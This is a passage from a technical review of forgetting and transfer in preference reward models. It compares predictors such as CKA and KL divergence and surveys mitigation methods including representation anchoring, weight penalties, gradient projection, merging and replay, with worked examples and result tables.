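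Ramasesh and colleagues also analysed a model whose features stay frozen during the second task, so that only the output weights change. How much an old input's output changes then depends on the dot products between its features and those of the new training inputs. The same argument applies to a reward head on frozen activations. Let D be the preferred response's activation minus the rejected one's for a pair from the first dataset, and let D′ and m′ be the same difference and the margin for a pair from the second. One training step on the second pair, with learning rate η, changes the first pair's margin by

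η · (1 − σ(m′)) · D · D′

With η = 0.5, m′ = 0 and D · D′ = −0.4, the old margin falls by 0.1. If D and D′ are at right angles, the margin does not change. CKA stays at 1 in both cases because the activations do not change, so in this model the overlap between the datasets determines how much is forgotten.

In experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues, however, forgetting was worst for tasks of intermediate similarity, so more overlap does not always mean more forgetting. If the second dataset were identical to the first, overlap would be greatest, but training would only continue the first task. A straight-line fit between dataset similarity and forgetting could miss this relationship entirely.

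Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, used a design closer to transfer between preference datasets. They took eight variants of the ImageNet image collection, such as sketches and cartoons, fine-tuned a pretrained model on one variant, and measured the change in accuracy on the other seven. They repeated this with each variant as the training set. These are the average changes for a model pretrained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about a million images:

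| Method | Average change on other variants |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 points |
| Training only the output layer | +0.7 |
| LoRA | +0.9 |
| Training a pattern added to the images | −4.5 |
| Averaging the weights of the pretrained model and three fine-tuned ones | +3.9 |

Full fine-tuning, which can change all of a model's features, did slightly better than training only the output layer, which leaves the features below it unchanged. The largest loss came from a method that changes the network's input but not its weights. For models pretrained on the much larger LAION-2B collection, full fine-tuning caused severe losses and training only the output layer worked best. Freezing the features can therefore help or hurt, depending on the starting model.

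### Changes in output as a predictor

Changes in a model's outputs may predict forgetting better than changes in its activations. *RL's Razor* compares several predictors of forgetting in a small network that classifies images. The network first learned to tell even digits from odd ones and to recognise items of clothing. It was then trained further on only the digits, and forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

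The digit task has many correct solutions, because any even digit is a correct answer when the input digit is even. Supervised training prescribed particular answers, while reinforcement learning rewarded any answer with the right parity. Each method produced about 500 results, which came from runs with different learning rates, schedules and training lengths, and included checkpoints from partway through training.

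The strongest predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's outputs before and after the further training. If p₀(y) and p(y) are the earlier and later probabilities of answer y, the divergence for one input is

KL(p₀, p) = Σ p₀(y) · log(p₀(y) / p(y))

where the sum covers all possible answers. The result is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Averaged over the new task's inputs, it requires no data from the old task. The R² values in the next table are the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve accounts for.

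| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, earlier to later outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, later to earlier outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Activation change, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 distance | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 distance | 0.34 |

An R² of about 0.5 supports an association between activation change and forgetting in this network. But the same amount of change went with different amounts of forgetting under different training methods. When forgetting was plotted against KL divergence, all methods fell on a single curve. In language models with 3 billion parameters, a quadratic fit of forgetting to KL divergence had an R² of 0.71.

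Two further experiments changed the outputs that the network learned. In the first, supervised training on the correct answers with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original network caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, a network trained on the outputs of another network, which had learned by reinforcement learning, matched that network's balance between learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that what a network learns to output matters more than the training method. They do not show that outputs matter independently of activations, because the different training targets presumably changed the activations too.

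*RL's Razor* also reports CKNNA, the nearest-neighbour version of CKA, for language models with similar accuracy on the new task. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning, which caused little forgetting, and 0.56 after supervised training, which caused more. Forgetting was greater where similarity was lower, as expected, but a comparison of two training methods is weak evidence that CKNNA can predict forgetting. The table of predictors includes L1 and L2 activation distances but not CKA or CKNNA, so the study did not test whether KL divergence predicts forgetting better than CKA or CKNNA does.

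The R² values come from curves fitted to the same runs they describe, and many checkpoints come from a single training run. All the results in the small network involve one old task and one new one. These results show that KL divergence can account for forgetting across training methods, but not that the same curve would hold for another pair of tasks.

### Old data or new data

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute that divergence on the new task is enough to predict forgetting. They argue that forgetting happens on old tasks, so what matters is divergence on old inputs. Divergence on new inputs can substitute for it only if the tasks are similar.

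Their argument rests on an upper bound. Let B be the largest possible difference between two rewards on the old task, H the maximum length of a response in tokens, and K the average KL divergence per token on the old task, measured on text written by the earlier model. Then

|change in average reward| ≤ B · √(H · K / 2)

With rewards between 0 and 1, responses of 100 tokens and an average divergence of 0.001, the bound is 0.22, or 22 percentage points. In theory, small divergences on old data therefore limit forgetting, but the limit is loose for long responses. A large divergence does not imply forgetting.

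Luo and colleagues tested a penalty on new-task divergence by training models that read both images and text on five tasks in sequence, from medical questions to financial charts. With reinforcement learning and no penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 59.34% when each task was tested immediately after training on it, and 48.46% when all five were tested at the end of the sequence. With the penalty, the figures were 58.67% and 52.15%. The penalty reduced forgetting in this model, but across three model sizes it did not consistently raise final accuracy, and it consistently made the models learn new tasks less well.

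These results do not refute *RL's Razor*, because penalizing divergence is different from using it to predict forgetting. That study trained its language models without a penalty and compared the resulting divergence. Divergence on digits also predicted forgetting of clothing, even though the two are not very similar. The two positions are compatible if the curve that links divergence to forgetting differs between pairs of tasks, in which case a curve that fits one pair very well could be useless for another.

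### Change as a symptom

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, which is enough runs for a proper correlation. The models learned geometric facts about cities on a map, such as the distance between two cities, and were then fine-tuned to calculate angles. Fine-tuning used only groups of cities from the same part of the world, and the test mixed cities from the Americas with cities from elsewhere.

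Models whose weights changed more during fine-tuning tended to do worse on the mixed test, with a correlation of −0.40. With 278 models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.49 to −0.30, so the two are almost certainly associated in this setting. The interval would run from about −0.98 to 0.91 if the same correlation came from only four models.

But a correlation of −0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation, which is too little to pick out good models. The final pretraining loss was about as strong a predictor, with a correlation of −0.41. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 best on the mixed test, about as many as a random choice would include.

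Yang and Park also explain how weight change could accompany poor results without being their original cause. In their account, pretraining leaves some models with a poor internal map of the cities, so fine-tuning has to reshape these models more, and they still generalise badly. Penalising changes in the activations did not make models with poor maps generalise well, and many failed to learn the new task. With the penalty, forgetting of the pretraining tasks fell by about half in one of the four models they tested for it and did not change in the other three.

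They then moved the activations of two poor models towards those of a good one. Accuracy on the mixed test rose from 0.09 to 0.28 for one and from 0.07 to 0.27 for the other. A similar experiment with Pythia-160M, a small language model, used invented facts about people, cities and countries. Ordinary fine-tuning of a weak version gave a score of 0.222 on the test questions. Keeping its activations near their starting point gave 0.244 to 0.291, and pulling them towards those of a stronger version gave 0.403, so where the activations moved mattered more than limiting how far they moved.

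None of these models was a reward model, but the same confounding could easily occur with reward models. A pretrained model that already represents response quality well might need only small changes to learn HelpSteer3 and might transfer well for the same reason. Across base models, larger changes would then be associated with larger losses of accuracy, even if limiting the change in any one model would not reduce its loss.

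### A decisive test for reward models

A test of forgetting should start from reward models that already work. Ten preference datasets give 90 ordered pairs of a first and a second dataset. For each pair, researchers would train a model on the first, save it, and continue training on the second with several learning rates, training lengths and random seeds. They would then measure the loss of accuracy on the first dataset and compare these predictors, all calculated between the two checkpoints except dataset similarity:

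| Predictor | Calculation | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| CKA or CCA distance | 1 minus the similarity at the scored token | None |
| Change along the reward head | Average size of w · ΔD, divided by the average size of the old margin | None |
| Divergence of preference probabilities | Average KL divergence between the old and new probabilities that one response beats the other | None |
| Reordered pairs | Share of pairs that the two checkpoints rank differently | None |
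| Weight distance | Length of the difference between the two sets of weights | None |
| Dataset similarity | First checkpoint's accuracy on the second dataset, before training on it | Those of the second dataset |

Here ΔD is the change in the difference between the two responses' activations. Preference probabilities are the natural reward-model counterpart to the outputs in *RL's Razor*, but changes in them would not perfectly predict the loss of accuracy either. Suppose one pair's margin falls from 3.0 to 1.5 and another's from 0.8 to −0.04. The divergence between the old and new probabilities is 0.082 for both pairs, but only the second pair changes order. The share of reordered pairs reflects this difference, but not whether a pair's order was correct before or after the change.

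Testing the transfer gap requires a different reference model, because the pretrained model has no reward head and so produces no margins or preference probabilities. Researchers could train a reward head on the pretrained model's frozen activations, using the source dataset's labels, and treat the result as the earlier checkpoint. They could then compare CKA with the other predictors on the same basis.

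Researchers must test the rule on datasets they did not use to fit it. To predict forgetting for one pair of datasets, they would exclude every run that involved either of them, leaving eight datasets and 56 ordered pairs for fitting. Withholding single runs at random would be too easy a test, because the remaining runs would include the same datasets in other combinations or with other seeds.

A simple baseline predicts the average loss of accuracy every time. If losses on the withheld datasets have a standard deviation of 4 points and a predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 3, its R² is 1 − 9/16, or 0.44. Sampling error limits the R² any predictor can achieve. If the true losses have a standard deviation of 4 points and measurement adds error with a standard deviation of 1.5, even a perfect forecast of the true losses would have an R² of only 0.88.

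Researchers should also choose the layer, texts and similarity measure before they see the losses of accuracy. A 32-layer model, three similarity measures and three sets of texts give 288 possible predictors. If none were related to forgetting, about 14 would still pass the usual 5% significance test.

The results also need separate analyses within and across pairs of datasets. Within a pair, longer training may increase both the size of the change and the loss of accuracy. Across pairs, forgetting may depend mainly on whether the labelling rules conflict, so a dataset with similar rules could cause a large change but little loss of accuracy. A single correlation over all the runs would mix these two relationships and could even have the opposite sign to the correlation within each pair.

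To test causation, researchers could train two groups of models on the second dataset, each with a different penalty applied to unlabelled response pairs from the first. The first penalty would limit how far the activation differences move along the reward head, and the second would limit only movement at right angles to it. They would set the penalty strengths so that both groups reach the same CKA distance and the same accuracy on the second dataset. If total change causes forgetting, the two groups should lose about the same amount of accuracy on the first dataset. If only movement along the head matters, the group with the first penalty should lose less.

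## Training methods that limit representation change or forgetting

Training the same model with and without a limit on internal change gives better evidence about cause than comparing models that happened to change by different amounts. Researchers have tried several kinds of limit, which differ in what they hold in place:

| Held in place | Typical method | Needed during training |
|---|---|---|
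| Activations | Penalty on distance from a frozen copy's activations | The earlier model |
| Weights | Penalty on distance from the earlier weights, early stopping, averaging checkpoints | The earlier weights or a validation set |
| Gradients | Removing the part of an update that would raise the loss on old data | Old labelled pairs |
| Outputs | Text-generation loss, or penalty on changed response probabilities | Text, or old prompts and responses |
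| Old data | Mixing old pairs into the new training | Old labelled pairs |

The first two kinds also depend on the reference checkpoint. A pretrained language model has not been trained on any preference dataset, so staying close to it does not specifically preserve what the reward model learned from an earlier one. To preserve that, the reference has to be the reward model saved after training on the earlier dataset.

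### How representation anchoring works

The anchored models in the comparison of distance and accuracy used a method called representation anchoring, or ANCHOR. Le and colleagues add one penalty to ordinary reward-model training:

1. Copy the pretrained model and freeze the copy.
2. Run the copy and the model in training on the same prompt and response.
3. Apply a mask that drops the prompt tokens and any padding, leaving only the T tokens of the response.
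4. At one layer, take the difference between the two models' activations at each remaining token. Square its length, average over the tokens and divide by the number of dimensions, d.
5. Do the same for the other response in the pair, add the two distances, multiply by a coefficient λ and add the result to the preference loss.

For one response, the distance is

D(x, y) = (1 / (T · d)) · Σ ‖h_t − h⁰_t‖²

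where h_t is the activation at token t in the model being trained and h⁰_t is the copy's. Suppose a response has two tokens and the activations have two dimensions. If the differences are (0.2, −0.4) and (1, 2), their squared lengths are 0.2 and 5, and D is 5.2 / 4 = 1.3. If the other response has a distance of 0.7, the penalty is 2λ.

The default version anchors the final layer with λ = 10⁻⁴. Le and colleagues chose this value by validation accuracy on HelpSteer3 and kept it for all datasets and both model families.

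The penalty is probably very small at this setting. If the activations are about 145 units long, as in the Llama reward model that Puri and Prakash studied, rotating all of them by 60 degrees would add only about 0.001 to the loss. Such a weak penalty can still matter for activations that the preference loss does not directly constrain. At the final layer, these are the activations of every token except the scored one, since the reward head uses only that token. Preferred responses in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens, so nearly all of the penalty applies to activations that have no direct effect on the score. The penalty influences the score mainly through the weights that all tokens share.

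### Anchoring compared with simpler limits

Anchoring might help only because it makes fine-tuning gentler. To test this, Le and colleagues trained models on HelpSteer3 with four simpler ways to limit fine-tuning. Weight interpolation scales the finished LoRA update to 75% of its size. Early stopping keeps the checkpoint with the best validation results on the source. Another method halves the LoRA rank to 8. L2-SP adds a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the current and pretrained weights.

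The table shows each student's gain over its weak teacher in percentage points. L2-SP has no Qwen results.

| Method | Llama: HelpSteer3 | Llama: Anthropic Helpful | Llama: UltraFeedback | Qwen: HelpSteer3 | Qwen: Anthropic Helpful | Qwen: UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 | −3.06 | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Weight interpolation | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 | −6.23 | −4.00 | −0.12 |
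| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 | −3.84 | −3.17 | −0.58 |
| LoRA with rank 8 | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 | −3.73 | −3.72 | −3.29 |
| L2-SP (λ = 10⁻⁴) | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 | – | – | – |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 | 0.33 | −2.61 | 4.69 |

With Llama, every method of limiting fine-tuning gave better results than plain training on both unseen datasets. With Qwen, interpolation, early stopping and a lower rank made results worse on all three datasets, so gentler fine-tuning alone does not explain ANCHOR's results.

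L2-SP is the closest competitor to ANCHOR. With λ set to 10⁻⁴, as in the table, it gained more than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback but about half as much on Anthropic Helpful. At 10⁻⁵, it gained 6.16 points on Anthropic Helpful and 7.58 on UltraFeedback, an average of 6.87, compared with 8.06 for ANCHOR and 3.13 for plain training. Its improvement over plain training was about three quarters of ANCHOR's. The table is still a fair comparison, because 10⁻⁴ gave L2-SP its best accuracy on the source, and a developer could not use an unseen dataset to choose λ.

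The choice of layer mattered about as much as whether to constrain weights or activations. Using ANCHOR on layers about halfway and three quarters of the way through the Llama model produced gains of 4.42 points on Anthropic Helpful and 8.22 on UltraFeedback, similar to those from L2-SP. Anchoring the final layer was better in eight of nine comparisons across three model-source combinations, though several differences were small.

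### How large the benefit is in general

ANCHOR worked unusually well with HelpSteer3 as the source. Across all 24 combinations of source, target and model family, anchored students were on average 0.92 points more accurate on the target than plainly trained ones, and they did better in 17. The average improvement was 2.95 points in the four combinations with HelpSteer3 as the source and 0.51 points in the other twenty. Anchoring lowered the accuracy on HelpSteer3 of the Llama model trained on Anthropic Helpful by 2.51 points.

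The best-of-four test on UltraFeedback shows how useful the Llama models would be for choosing among several responses.

| Source | Plain training | Confident predictions | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 45.17% | 47.09% | 48.86% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 44.18% | 44.21% | 45.24% |
| UltraFeedback | 53.55% | 52.84% | 55.47% |

ANCHOR came first for every source and improved on plain training by an average of 2.22 points. The 1.06-point gain for Anthropic Helpful could easily be chance. If the test has about as many prompts as UltraFeedback has test pairs (1,728), the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.2 points.

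In a short timed run, ANCHOR took 4.11 minutes, about 14% longer than plain training (3.62 minutes), and used almost the same peak memory. The extra time comes from running the frozen copy, which developers can discard after training.

### The failure on Anthropic Helpful

Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3 did badly on Anthropic Helpful with every method compared for limiting representation change or forgetting. The anchored student reached 56.82% accuracy, below both the student trained without anchoring and the much smaller teacher (59.43%). Stronger anchoring lowered accuracy further, and anchoring the middle layers gave 55.43%.

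The Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 58.40% on Anthropic Helpful, also slightly below the teacher, so weak labels are not the main problem here. The same model reached 67.63% when it was trained on the same prompts and responses with labels from SEAM, a method in which the small teacher chooses labels after reading the large model's reasons.

With SEAM's labels, accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell to 64.15%, compared with 76.07% for ANCHOR. The labellers of the two datasets seem to have preferred partly different qualities, and a penalty that preserves pretrained activations gives a model no information about which of these the target dataset's labellers preferred.

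### Merging reward models

Merging averages the weights of two or more checkpoints, and weight interpolation is a simple case of it. Developers can merge reward models trained on different datasets, or the checkpoints from before and after a second round of training.

If the weight changes are small, the merged model's activations are roughly the average of the original models' activations. Let w₁ and w₂ be the two reward heads, and D₁ and D₂ the differences between the preferred and rejected responses' activations in the two models. Then

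merged margin ≈ (w₁ · D₁ + w₂ · D₂ + w₁ · D₂ + w₂ · D₁) / 4

The first two terms are the models' own margins. The other two each combine one model's head with the other model's activations. If both models have almost the same head, the merged margin is close to the average of the two margins. If they started with separate random heads, the mixed terms may be close to zero or have the wrong sign. Merging therefore works best when the reward models start from the same head as well as the same language model.

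In one possible outcome of the bicycle lock example, helpfulness training lowered the harmlessness margin from 1.5 to −0.8. Merging the checkpoints from before and after this training would give a margin of about 0.35, so the model would rank the pair correctly again. But a helpfulness pair whose margin had risen from −0.6 to 0.4 would end at −0.1, so the merged model would misrank it. A developer can give one checkpoint more weight, but some trade-off usually remains.

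Merging a pretrained classifier with three fine-tuned ones by averaging them improved transfer in Hwang and colleagues' image experiments. A pretrained language model is less suitable for merging into a reward model because it has no trained reward head, and scaling down the LoRA update to bring the reward model most of the way back to the pretrained model worked badly. Averaging only working reward models avoids this problem.

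A developer can also average the scores of separate reward models. This avoids the approximation and works with unrelated heads, but it requires running every model and putting the scores on a common scale before averaging them.

### Preserving the ability to generate text

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* uses its text-generation loss to limit changes in what the activations can produce, rather than in the activations themselves. Training minimises

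preference loss + α · text loss

where α sets the balance. A simple text loss is the average of −log P(next token) over the preferred response. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5, that word contributes 0.69. If preference training lowers the probability to 0.1, the contribution rises to 2.30, so the text loss pushes the activation back towards a useful prediction.

Anchoring resists all movement away from the old activation, even harmless movement, while the text loss allows movement that keeps or improves the predictions. This could help the model learn preferences, but it also lets the model adapt to the writing style of the source dataset, which may not help on another dataset. When the scored token is the end marker, it has no next token to predict, so the text loss doesn't directly constrain its activation.

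The text loss and ANCHOR, like head-first training, are meant to protect pretrained features. Le and colleagues did not include a text loss in their comparison, so their results do not show whether it transfers better than ANCHOR.

### Penalising a fall in CKA

A penalty can also use CKA itself. Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping Representation Similarity in Finetuning for Medical Image Analysis*, fine-tuned a pretrained image model on five medical datasets. In one version, they added a penalty of 1 − CKA to the classification loss. Their own method, RepSim, is instead designed to match the covariance of the old and new activations after the best possible rotation.

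| Training | CKA with pretrained model | Average score on the medical datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.52 | 72.02 |
| CKA penalty | 0.76 | 68.79 |
| RepSim | 0.68 | 71.03 |

Keeping CKA high therefore didn't lower scores on the new task much, especially with RepSim. But those scores don't measure whether the model retained any earlier ability.

In a reward model, a CKA penalty would stay at zero even if training reversed the sign of every activation and therefore every ranking. RepSim's condition is even looser. Once the best rotation is found, only the variances along the principal components have to match, so texts could swap representations without penalty. ANCHOR compares representations token by token, so it would penalise both changes.

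### Projecting gradients

Gradient projection allows activations and weights to move, provided that a step does not raise the loss on old data. *HPSv3++*, the image reward model whose accuracy on its old dataset fell by 1.1 points, used this method. At every step, training computes a gradient g from new pairs and a second gradient, g_old, from old pairs. If their dot product is positive, a step on the new data should also lower the old loss, so g stays as it is. Otherwise, training replaces it with

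g − (g · g_old / ‖g_old‖²) · g_old

Suppose g = (3, 1) and g_old = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −2, so an ordinary step with a learning rate of 0.01 would raise the old loss by about 0.02. The projected gradient is (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2), which is perpendicular to g_old. To a first approximation, a step using this gradient and the same learning rate leaves the old loss unchanged and lowers the new loss by 0.08 instead of 0.10.

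The protection is incomplete for three reasons. The old loss can still rise over many steps because its gradient changes during training. A small batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient for the whole old dataset. *HPSv3++* used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the actual step is generally no longer at right angles to g_old.

Projection also does very little when the two gradients are almost at right angles, as they were on average in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. At a cosine of −0.01, projection would remove a component only 1% as long as the gradient. The small loss in *HPSv3++* may be due more to its single pass through the data and its learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 20 to 40 times lower than the rates in *CRISP*.

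Zhang and colleagues made the comparison that *HPSv3++* lacks, though with models that generate text. They used supervised fine-tuning on three preference tasks in sequence, with and without A-GEM, which applies the same projection rule. A-GEM reduced forgetting from 0.043 to 0.013 on their scale from 0 to 1 and raised the final average score from 0.720 to 0.740. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, did about as well, with forgetting of 0.013 and a final score of 0.736.

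### Replaying old preferences

Ordinary replay trains the model on stored pairs from earlier datasets with the usual loss, which keeps widening the pairs' margins even after the model ranks them correctly. If few pairs are stored, the model may memorise them.

COPR, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, gives each stored prompt a fixed target, a set of relative probabilities for its ranked responses. COPR penalizes the model when the model is further from these targets than it was at the start of the new task, and increases the penalty's weight for as long as this continues. The main experiments stored 5% of the old data.

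| Training | Final average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| COPR | 0.774 | 0.029 |
| COPR with replay towards the same targets, without the limit | 0.755 | 0.031 |
| COPR without any term for old tasks | 0.700 | 0.054 |
| DPO with ordinary replay | 0.758 | 0.024 |

Old data clearly helped, and storing more of it generally reduced forgetting, from 0.041 with 1% of the old data to 0.019 with 10%. Turning the fixed targets into a constraint with an adjustable weight reduced forgetting by only 0.002 compared with training towards the same targets. COPR's main advantage is a higher final score. It forgot slightly more than DPO with replay, but it had learned the tasks better.

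Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, argue that three tasks are too few and train text-generating models on six preference datasets in sequence. Their method has three parts:

- **Replay.** After each task, a random 20% of its data goes into a store of fixed size, from which the oldest examples drop out first.
- **A loss that ignores easy pairs.** The DPO loss is multiplied by (1 − σ(m))², where m is the reward margin. At a margin of 3, the slope falls from 0.05 to 0.0003, so pairs that the model has learned well hardly affect the weights. At −3, it rises from 0.95 to 1.13.
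- **A correction to the weight update.** After each task, the method discards the smallest components of the LoRA update and halves the part that lies in the same directions as earlier updates. If the only earlier update was along (1, 0), a new update of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.3, 0.8).

The last step halves any overlap with earlier updates, even when that overlap would have helped on the old tasks. Gradient projection changes the update only when the new gradient opposes the old one.

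Li and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison of several kinds of limit. The table averages two measures of overlap with reference texts and a language model's quality ratings, each on a scale of 100:

| Training | Average change on earlier tasks | Final average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | −13.36 | 22.34 |
| Gradient constraints (GEM) | −11.90 | 25.93 |
| Weight penalty (elastic weight consolidation) | −8.75 | 26.09 |
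| Ordinary replay | −4.46 | 32.22 |
| LifeAlign | +0.91 | 37.67 |
| Joint training on all tasks | – | 38.00 |

Replay prevented much more forgetting than the weight penalty or gradient constraints. In the quality ratings, adding the new loss to replay reduced forgetting from 7.02 to 4.47 points, and adding the weight correction reduced it to 0.01. LifeAlign's advantage over replay was smaller with a Llama model, whose quality ratings fell 2.62 points with ordinary replay and rose 2.10 with LifeAlign.

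Li and colleagues did not run COPR on their six tasks, so it is unclear how much LifeAlign improves on COPR. The results in both studies also come from evaluations of generated text, and pairwise accuracy in a reward model might respond differently. Replay and LifeAlign's loss would be easy to apply to a reward model, since both need only preference pairs and margins.

### Noisy labels or preserved features

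All the anchored students in Le and colleagues' study learned from a small teacher's labels, some of which were wrong. Anchoring may have helped by preserving useful pretrained features or by making the teacher's mistakes harder to learn. Fitting an isolated wrong label usually requires changes that other pairs do not support, and a penalty on change discourages such changes in particular.

Anchoring improved accuracy slightly more on the source dataset than on the unseen target datasets, with average gains of 1.12 and 0.92 points. Anchored students matched or beat plainly trained ones in all 12 cases on the source, but in only 17 of 24 on the target datasets. If preserved features were the main reason anchoring helps, the gains should be larger on the target datasets. These results fit better with resistance to noise, or with less overfitting in general, than with a specific benefit for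 transfer.

The anchored student's better probe results do not settle the question either, because learning the teacher's mistakes could also have made the plain student's activations less informative.

For Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, plain training reached about 61% with the original labels and 54% with the teacher's labels. Anchoring with the teacher's labels also reached about 61%. An anchored model trained on the original labels would help separate the two explanations, but the study didn't include one. If that model also scored about 61%, anchoring would only be compensating for bad labels. A score near 68% would mean that anchoring adds almost 7 points even with the original labels, which would be much stronger evidence that internal change harms transfer. A smaller gain would still be ambiguous because the original labels contain errors too.

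Results from sequential training methods give good evidence that constraining training can reduce forgetting, but little evidence about the role of activations, because neither Zhang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured how far the activations moved. Replay may even move them further than training without replay, while keeping the rankings on earlier data correct.

In one experiment in *HPSv3++*, the researchers trained the model further on unlabelled groups of images to either widen or narrow the spread of scores within each group. This spread had shrunk greatly in Puri and Prakash's models. Accuracy on the old dataset stayed near 77.5% with widening and fell from 77.3% to 75.5% with narrowing. Shrinking all the scores uniformly would have left every ranking intact, so the narrowing must also have changed the order of some images. The loss is small, but it suggests that training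 a model to give similar scores can itself damage rankings.

### Old datasets and unseen ones

Replay is the best first choice when the old preference pairs are still available. It trains the model directly on the rankings that the developer wants to keep, and even a few per cent of the old data can help. Gradient projection needs the same data and an extra gradient at each step, and the related method GEM did much worse than replay in Li and colleagues' comparison.

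If the old labels are gone but the prompts and responses remain, a developer can penalise changes in the margins that the saved reward model assigned to them. Without any old texts, the developer can only anchor the new training to the saved reward model, merge the two checkpoints, or freeze the old model and train a small correction, as FLoRA does for robots. These options are less reliable because the training includes no check on the old rankings.

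Replay cannot protect accuracy on an unseen dataset, because the developer has no pairs from it to store. Anchoring to the pretrained model or using L2-SP is more suitable, and the developer can set the strength of either method by validation accuracy on the source data. Outside HelpSteer3, ANCHOR helped by only about half a point on average, so a small set of labelled pairs from the new dataset would probably help more.

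Using the wrong reference model can undo this benefit. In a second round of preference training, a penalty that pulls the activations towards the pretrained language model also pulls them away from what the reward model learned in the first round.
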